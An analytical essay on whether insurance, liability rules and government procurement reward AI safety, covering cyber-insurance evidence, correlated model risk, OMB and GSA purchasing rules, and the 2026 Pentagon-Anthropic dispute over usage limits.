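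Insurers usually judge a company's defences by a long questionnaire, which often fails to capture how the company has set them up. For example, a company might truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even though an old administrator account still needs only a password. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers can't measure such differences, so they set most prices by a company's revenue or industry. As a result, a company that improves its security may not pay less for insurance.

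This seems to conflict with the discounts of up to 25% that cyber insurers give for excellent security. Both can be true if only a few customers get the discount. The discount may also be too small to matter, since 25% of a $200,000 premium is $50,000, which would not pay for one security engineer.

Insurers also had trouble learning which safeguards worked. The lawyers they supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, since the other side could use it in a lawsuit.

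Critics and advocates agree that competition made insurers less strict. Schwarcz and Wolff say many insurers stick with questionnaires because customers upset by stricter checks could go to a rival. Trout and colleagues describe a cycle in which insurers relax their requirements when competing hard for customers, then raise prices sharply when losses follow. After ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' prices.

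Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. But Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread it much earlier, and limited the rise in ransomware, if reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and oversight bodies had pressed them to set minimum requirements.

The best evidence that some insurers prevented losses comes from comparing their loss ratios, the share of premiums spent on claims. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues credit the best groups' results to careful selection of customers, required safeguards and good advice. But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio without preventing any hacks, by charging more or choosing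 customers who were already careful.

In a German survey, losses to insured businesses rose by about 70% in four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurance may have helped, but businesses that buy it may also be better run. A fairer test would compare insurers that began requiring the same safeguard at different times, and check whether their existing customers suffered fewer hacks afterwards.

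### Whether AI insurers could do better

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be harder for insurers to manage than cyber risk. Companies can leave many AI incidents unreported, and a hacked company may never learn that the attacker used AI. Few insurers employ people who can examine a complex AI system, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work best. Insurers might therefore hire lawyers and demand symbolic safeguards that protect policyholders in court without making their AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

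Insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber checklists for AI. Erin Kenneally studied 357 publicly known AI incidents and found that no standard cyber safeguard would have helped in 329 of them (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). For instance, a password check does not stop an authorised agent from inventing a legal citation. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence on AI risk, so it benefits if they think their existing checks are inadequate.

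AIUC's founders are more hopeful. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI insurance to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. They obviously stand to gain from the comparison, but Trout and colleagues answer several of the objections in their longer report.

Its main reply is that insurers can test AI systems without waiting for years of claims. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, yet they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. But engineers could trace how a broken pump might lead to a meltdown, while nobody can yet trace a language model's mistakes nearly as well.

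Trout and colleagues also argue that AI companies can share failure data more freely, because knowing how often a model invents facts does not help an attacker. They want reinsurers to insist on minimum requirements so that insurers do not undercut one another.

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report risks and incidents, as California has begun to do. Trout and colleagues also want mandatory reporting of severe incidents, and they concede that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. The two sides disagree mainly about what insurers would do with better data. Evidence from cyber insurance suggests that discounts are most likely to reduce frequent, measurable errors, which customers already have good reason to avoid.

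### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works best when losses happen separately. AI losses may not, because most businesses' AI systems run on models from the same three developers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. Its claims average $10 million a year, or $10,000 per company. It wants to hold enough money to pay every claim in 99.7% of years, and its investors expect an 8% annual return on the money it holds beyond the average claims. The table leaves out the insurer's other costs.

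| How the losses occur | Money the insurer needs | Insurance premium per company |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | $20 million | $10,800 |
| All together, because every company uses one model | $1 billion | $89,200 |
| In four groups, each using a different model | $250 million | $29,200 |
| In four groups, with models that fail twice as often | $250 million | $38,400 |

When every company uses the same model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is the same as when losses occur separately, but the insurance costs more than eight times as much.

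The table also shows that an insurer might prefer its customers to use four unreliable models instead of one reliable one. It could give discounts for choosing an unpopular model and charge more to insure the safest one because so many companies had chosen it.

Trout and colleagues note that most agent builders keep a rival developer's model as a backup. This helps when the main model stops working, but not when it keeps working and gives everyone the same wrong answer.

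### Whether a customer's discount reaches the developer

A developer gains from its customers' insurance discounts only if the discounts lead them to choose its model or pay more for it. Suppose 10,000 companies each saved $5,000 a year on insurance by using a safer model. Even if the developer captured all $50 million through higher prices, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Customers would save little or nothing if their policies excluded failures of the underlying model.

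An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. An insurer that compensated the wholesaler for its agent's mistake could pursue the model's developer. But the insurer would generally have no greater rights than the wholesaler, so the disclaimers and liability cap in the vendor's contract would protect the developer from the insurer too.

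Usage data could link insurance more closely to safety. Trout and colleagues propose that developers tell insurers whether a customer has left the content filters on and how often the developer blocks that customer's requests. A developer that shared this data could win business by making its customers cheaper to insure. Some of the filters also protect people other than the customer.

### How developers insure themselves

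Insurers could reward developers directly by selling them cover, but developers are harder to insure than their customers. Thousands of companies use AI agents, and the agents' mistakes will eventually give insurers plenty of data. Only a handful of companies build the leading models, too few to spread the risk, and none has yet caused a catastrophe that insurers could study.

Dey (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared this with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive sets money aside for losses, but no outside insurer has its own money at risk or a reason to check the developer's safeguards.

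Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company was reportedly using some of its own money for legal settlements. In the filing, Anthropic also discloses that some of its indemnities have no cap and that insurance for its directors and officers is getting more expensive.

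A developer that pays for its own losses has a strong reason to prevent them, as long as it can afford to pay. In 2025 Trout estimated that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and thought a sudden liability of that size would plausibly bankrupt most AI start-ups. Trout saw Anthropic as a possible exception because it was the most likely to be able to raise more money. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It therefore has less need to insure the losses that insurers can cover, and they cannot cover larger ones.

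In its October 2026 filing, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current policy may not provide enough cover.

The arithmetic supports this warning, even though companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Trout puts the surplus of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to back all their other policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $20 trillion. If someone used a model to start a pandemic of that size, the damage would be about 18 times the surplus. Existing policies would also exclude many smaller disasters,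 such as failures of critical infrastructure.

### Making developers buy cover

Liability gives a developer no further financial reason to limit harm once the damage would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. The article proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an accident caused $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion for the risk the developer took, while the developer can still pay.

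Other proposals would require developers to buy insurance. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that a requirement would stop careful developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with the reckless ones. According to the 2025 article, the requirement should cover only catastrophes and bar developers from relying on insurers they own (captives). The article adds that the requirement should lead developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers.

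A single insurer would avoid one of cyber insurance's main problems because it would have no rivals to undercut its safety requirements. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to check on them. The mutual could also fund safety research that benefits every developer. A supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that liability alone cannot solve the problem of funding such research.

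The model for insurance that rewards safer AI is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual insurer that charged better-run plants less. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then declined sharply. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and already answered to a federal regulator. AI developers compete for the same customers, and peer inspection would require them to show their rivals how their safeguards work.

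Trout and colleagues want the government to pay for losses that the mutual can't cover, as it would after a very large nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. In return for covering AI disasters, a government could require security measures and charge developers according to their risk. Free coverage would subsidise dangerous work. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that federal support for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard.

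## Government purchasing rules and prices

Governments buy the same AI models as companies, but under different rules. A company can pick a vendor for any reason and keep that reason private, while a public body usually has to publish what it wants and how it will choose, and then attach standard clauses to the contract. If it ignores its own criteria, a losing bidder can challenge the award. A president or minister can also tell every agency at once what to demand from vendors.

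These rules could help a safer vendor, since a single requirement can apply to every bidder for every agency's contracts. But an official cannot pay more for a model just because they suspect it is safer; the published criteria have to give safety some weight.

### Where safety can enter a tender

Safety can make a vendor eligible to bid. Federal agencies, for example, must generally use cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval, even when alternatives are cheaper. Private buyers' security questionnaires set similar entry requirements.

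The agency can also award points for safety when it compares bids, which lets a safer vendor beat a cheaper one. But under one common US method, the agency chooses the cheapest bid that meets its minimum requirements, so a vendor gains nothing by exceeding them.

A government contract can impose duties on the vendor after the award, such as reporting incidents or submitting to tests. These duties cost the vendor money, and they favour safer vendors only if the agency checks compliance and acts on failures.

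### What ten points are worth

Suppose a state benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer the public's questions. It gives 60 points for quality, 10 for safety and 30 for price. The lowest bid gets all 30 price points, and the others get

price points = 30 × lowest bid ÷ own bid

Two vendors tie on quality. The ordinary vendor bids $1,000,000 and scores 4 out of 10 for safety, while the safer vendor scores 9. The safer vendor can therefore lose five points on price and still tie overall. A bid of $1,200,000 would get 25 price points, five fewer than the ordinary vendor's bid, so the safer vendor can bid up to 20% more without falling behind.

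If price is worth W points and the safer vendor leads by d points on safety, it can bid up to W ÷ (W − d) times its rival's price without losing. The table shows the largest premium this allows.

| Lead on safety, out of 10 | Price carries 30 points | Price carries 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 3% |
| 5 points | 20% | 9% |
| 10 points | 50% | 20% |

The weight on price and the spread of the scores matter as much as the weight on safety. If the office judges safety by reading each vendor's description of its own methods, every serious bidder may score 8 or 9, and the ten points will hardly affect the result. The same ten points would affect it far more if the office used a test that separated safe models from unsafe ones.

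A tender like this puts a published price on safety, which nobody can calculate from Ramp's data on private spending. But US federal agencies more often compare ratings and prices by judgement than by formula, so outsiders may struggle to work out how much a better safety rating was worth to the agency.

### What the White House asks agencies to demand

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" systems, broadly those whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must train staff to oversee these systems, offer appeals to the people affected, and stop using systems that don't meet the memo's minimum practices. An agency that waives a practice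 must publish the waiver and the reasons for it.

These rules protect people who aren't part of the sale, such as a veteran whom an AI system wrongly marks as ineligible for care. But the duties fall on the agency, so a vendor gains from them only if its model makes compliance easier and the agency takes that into account when it buys.

The companion memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI in a timely and cost-effective way. It covers risks to privacy and civil rights and, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, applies from market research to the end of the contract. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI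 laws and policies, stresses competition, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and the lowest cost to the taxpayer. An agency can still pay more for a better product under such a policy, but it has to justify the difference.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December OMB turned it into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memo M-26-04. Federal contracts for language models must now require "truth-seeking", which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which forbids developers to build in partisan judgements that users did not ask for.

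Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (a model card or similar), guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests and the kinds of output that safety filters block. These extra requests should focus on truth-seeking and neutrality, so an agency would ask about a safety filter mainly to find out whether it slants the model's answers.

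M-26-04 uses all three routes into a purchase. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, and they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A footnote also lets them use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids, provided they announce this in the tender. An agency could therefore award points for a model card that reports strong safeguards against misuse, but it is not required to.

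### The clause GSA rewrote twice

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, went further in March 2026 with a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Much of the clause protected the government's data. Vendors could not train models on it, had to keep it apart from other customers' data and had to delete it when the contract ended. They also had to report security incidents within 72 hours.

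The draft was much less favourable to safeguards for outsiders. It gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A vendor's rule against helping with mass surveillance would presumably count as such a policy if the surveillance were legal. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it was unclear what should happen when a model had learned to refuse. On this point the government was asking for less safety for third parties than vendors offered, at least in its own use of the models.

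GSA softened its draft clause in June. According to *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), by the law firm Venable, the new draft limited the licence to the work in the contract and to commercially available features. It also replaced a ban on all foreign AI with limits on foreign governments' control. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the neutrality terms and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

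The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley, said GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, so it may still prevail over a vendor's usage policy in a dispute.

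Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that most of the neutrality language is gone from the policy. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased, or degrades its performance.

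The government can suspend a model at any time and run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. These tests are a stronger check than a certificate because they examine the model that officials actually use. Under the March draft, GSA could also keep its tests secret, which would make it harder for vendors to train their models to pass. But the clause sets no minimum safety score, and the penalty for failure is modest. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value, or $150,000 on a $600,000 order.

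The table sorts the main federal demands by what they protect.

| Concern | Main demands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Security | No training on government data; reports of incidents within 72 hours | GSA's March draft |
| Security | Limits on foreign governments' control | GSA's June draft |
| Reliability | Accurate answers that admit uncertainty; notice if performance falls | M-26-04; GSA's final clause |
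| Political neutrality | No built-in partisan judgements | M-26-04 |
| Harm to others | Human oversight and appeals for people affected by decisions | M-25-21 |
| Harm to others | Better detection of illegal or prohibited output | GSA's March and June drafts |

The demands about harm to others mostly concern people the government itself might treat badly. Neither M-26-04 nor GSA's March draft covers whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Some developers publish such test results in their model cards, but an agency that receives a card has no duty to prefer the vendor with the better results.

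### From $1 to half price

In the second half of 2025, federal agencies could get several leading chatbots for almost nothing, so they were not paying extra for safety in those deals. ChatGPT Enterprise had been in GSA's catalogue at $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. In August 2025 OpenAI offered it to each agency for $1 for the year, however many people used it. The deal was part of OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates for the whole government. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google charged each agency $0.47 for Gemini.

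At such prices, a scoring formula can turn a difference of cents into a large difference in points. If the benefits office had received bids of $0.47 and $1, the higher bidder would have got 14.1 price points and the lower bidder 30. Even the maximum ten-point lead on safety could not have made up for those 53 cents. OneGov did not use this formula, but when vendors give their products away, safety can have little effect on the price.

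A vendor might sell at a loss to get officials used to its product, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shows how that can work. HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, after the $1 offer. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that by October 2026, with the discount about to expire, HHS was planning to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition. HHS argued that only Claude could provide continuity, but any leading model can handle the needs it listed, such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis.

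Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the HHS notice looked like an admission of dependence, and questioned whether it justified skipping a competition. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped it win over HHS initially, but the department said it was staying to avoid interrupting the Claude service it already had. It planned to hold a competition for several vendors later.

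OpenAI was first to replace its promotional price. Under GSA's September 2026 agreement, agencies pay for what they use, at 50% off the usual price per token and with no minimum purchase. OpenAI also dropped its $15 monthly fee per user and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments until the end of 2028. Anthropic followed in October with 40% off (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its $0.47 offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). In September, GSA began charging agencies for its own AI platform, USAi, which had been free (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

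At list prices, an agency with 10,000 staff that uses $10 of tokens per person each month would spend $1.2 million a year. After discounts, it would pay OpenAI $600,000 or Anthropic $720,000. A year earlier, either would have cost it $1. Anthropic would now cost 20% more than OpenAI, the same premium that a five-point lead on safety justified in the benefits office's tender.

Anthropic's smaller discount does not show that the agency was rewarding safety. List prices and the number of tokens per task differ between vendors, so the agency might still pay less for Claude than for a model with a larger discount. Anthropic could also have negotiated a higher price because demand for Claude exceeded its computing capacity, or because departments like HHS already relied on Claude.

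In its agreement with OpenAI, the government was clearly trying to pay less. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's pages, lists "most-favored pricing protections" among OpenAI's terms. Such clauses usually promise a buyer a price at least as good as comparable customers get. OpenAI must also give GSA figures on use and savings, but the post mentions no duty to report how safely the models performed.

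By September, GSA had claimed that OneGov's AI deals saved $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. That is about two ChatGPT subscriptions per employee at the old price. Agencies were unlikely to have bought that many, so the figure probably reflects list prices more than money saved. The claim does show that officials in charge of buying AI want credit for saving money.

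### Europe, Britain and California

The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, last updated in March 2025, address harm to others more fully. Public bodies can choose whether to use them. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems promise to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet agreed levels of accuracy and security.

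These promises come closer to protecting third parties than the US neutrality rules do, because a system can work well for the office that bought it and still harm citizens. But the clauses only set out what a supplier must do, and leave its pay for doing that well and its liability for failure to the rest of the contract.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 tells public bodies to choose the "most advantageous" tender, which need not be the cheapest. The government's 2020 guidelines on buying AI advise buyers to assess the risks and benefits before they invite bids and to involve people with different kinds of expertise. Since 2021 central departments have also generally had to reserve at least 10% of the marks in large tenders for social value, such as local jobs or lower carbon emissions. Britain could go further on AI by reserving marks for safety in the same way. Vendors would then know before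 they built a product that safety could win them business.

California relies more on disclosure. Under guidelines the state issued in 2024, bidders must say whether their products contain generative AI, and departments must assess the risks before they buy. The assessment covers harm to residents as well as leaks of the state's data, and it gives officials a reason to reject a dangerous product. Among vendors that pass, though, the safer one has an advantage only if the department also scores safety when it compares bids.

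| Buyer | Main way safety enters | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Eligibility and duties after award | The government; people affected by high-impact decisions |
| EU public bodies using the model clauses | Duties after award | People affected by high-risk systems |
| UK public bodies | Can be scored, if the buyer chooses | Depends on the tender |
| California departments | Disclosure and risk assessment before purchase | The state and its residents |

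### Whether agencies act on the rules

No published study compares the safety scores, prices and winners of a large set of AI tenders, so nobody knows how often a safer bid has beaten a cheaper one. The HHS notice is a single case, and the department skipped the competition in which safety might have earned points.

Enforcement is also largely untested. GSA's clause has applied for less than two months. M-26-04 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures, but they need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If agencies rely on a vendor's own tests, their checks will have the same weakness as private security questionnaires.

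A vague principle also gives a contracting officer little to enforce. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, argues that agencies need "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into working procedures. For example, the benefits office could test each model on 500 questions from real applicants and deduct one point for every five harmful answers. Two officials using this test would reach much the same score, whereas they might choose different vendors if told only to prefer trustworthy AI.

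Industry's reaction to GSA's final clause was also mixed. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found some earlier critics relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

Researchers could use existing government records to collect several hundred tenders, note the weight each one gave to safety, and compare the winner's price and score with those of the runner-up. This would show whether safety points ever changed who won. To study enforcement, they could count how often agencies ran their own tests, suspended a model or withheld payment. They would also need to record the reasons, since leaking data and helping with a cyberattack are different kinds of safety failure. Losing bids are often confidential, so a government auditor would be better placed than an academic to compare them with winning bids.

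### Paying for tests instead of models

Governments also spend money on AI safety without buying models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, including for dangerous capabilities that purchasing rules seldom mention. Their budgets show that taxpayers will pay for third-party safety, but the money goes to the testers. A developer that does well in the tests earns nothing unless customers or regulators act on the results.

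OMB makes the same distinction between testing a model for an agency's own purchase and developing test methods for general use. M-26-04 does not govern agencies' work on general methods, such as those for red-teaming AI. An institute that publishes a test helps every buyer, including those who contributed nothing.

Shared testing makes economic sense. Suppose a thorough test of a model's resistance to misuse costs $200,000, and 100 agencies are considering that model. Testing it separately would cost them $20 million in total, but few agencies would pay for a test because most of the benefit would go to other people. An institute could run the test once and give every agency the result.

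The result would affect sales only if agencies used it in their tenders. In March 2026, GSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a joint effort to improve how the government evaluates AI before buying it, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a weak source that relayed other reports. If that work produced a misuse test that agencies had to use when scoring bids, public buyers could pay for a kind of safety that private customers have little reason to pay for. The benefits office could give the ten points to the model that best resisted misuse, even though most of the people protected would never use the office's assistant.

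## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

A government can use its tenders to reward safeguards, but it can also refuse to buy from a vendor because of them. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to buy from Anthropic in 2026 because the company would not lift two limits on the military's use of Claude.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

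American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

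That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

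The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed to say "we are very close here".

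### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the broader law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the narrower law. On 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government dropped the claim. Lin added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

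The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the department will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains one. The majority held that this was a risk under the law, however good Anthropic's intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its usage limits.

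| | California district court | D.C. Circuit panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Trump's order, the boycott and one designation blocked | The other designation upheld |

Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude. But the Pentagon can keep removing it from its own systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

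On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

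### Why each side refused

Hegseth mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that "unelected tech executives" should not have a veto. The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack couldn't wait for a software company to answer the phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

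Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

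Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and build a profile of each person. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

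The government could reply that Congress should fix an outdated law, since nobody elected Anthropic to do it. That is a good argument against letting a company set military policy, but it doesn't mean a company must sell its product for every legal purpose. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

### Reliability, permission and the final say

Suppose a drone guided by Claude would attack the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 strikes. That error rate is a property of the model, and tests could estimate it. Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on the rate and still disagree about whether Anthropic's contract should allow customers to use Claude in drones, who decides whether the rate is acceptable, and who can make an exception in an emergency.

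The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed least about reliability. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it tests each new model before deploying it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges worried about unpredictability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same worry would apply to a rival's model.

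The limits on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or technically stop a prohibited use, so the department could have broken the limits without Anthropic knowing. This weakens the fear that Anthropic would interrupt an operation. It also means the limits would have protected the public only if the department chose to honour them.

By Anthropic's reasoning, the limit on weapons could end once models become reliable enough. The limit on surveillance would matter more as models improve, because a better model can be used to watch more people.

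The two limits also differ in whom they protect. An unreliable weapon can kill the buyer's own soldiers as well as civilians, so the military has a selfish reason to care about reliability. A ban on mass surveillance protects citizens from the buyer itself. An agency that wants the option of surveillance would pay less for a model that comes with the ban, if it bought the model at all. Hegseth's January order ruled out selling such a model even at a discount, because vendors had to accept any lawful use to get a contract.

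### What rivals accepted

Axios reported that OpenAI's Pentagon deal included red lines similar to Anthropic's. But Amodei described the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He had an obvious reason to disparage a rival that had just won the Pentagon's business.

Both accounts could be partly true. If OpenAI's contract includes the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth required, its red lines may mostly repeat what the law already forbids or may rely on safeguards in the model. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban that would apply even where the law allowed the use. The two companies' limits could therefore differ in substance even if both described them in the same words.

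Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. But he was bargaining at the time, so his claim is weak evidence of what companies such as Google had agreed to. Opinion inside the rival companies was divided, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was earning almost that much every day. If the department had been paying evenly over the two years, about $133 million was left when the ban began. It is unclear whether the agreement formally ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not been terminated.

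Anthropic could lose much more revenue from other companies. It told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

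| Possible loss | Amount | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the defence agreement | At most about $133 million, if payments were even | Exclusion upheld |
| Use of Claude in contractors' defence work | Not disclosed | Exclusion upheld |
| All business with federal agencies and defence contractors | Billions of dollars in 2026, by Anthropic's estimate | Wider bans blocked |

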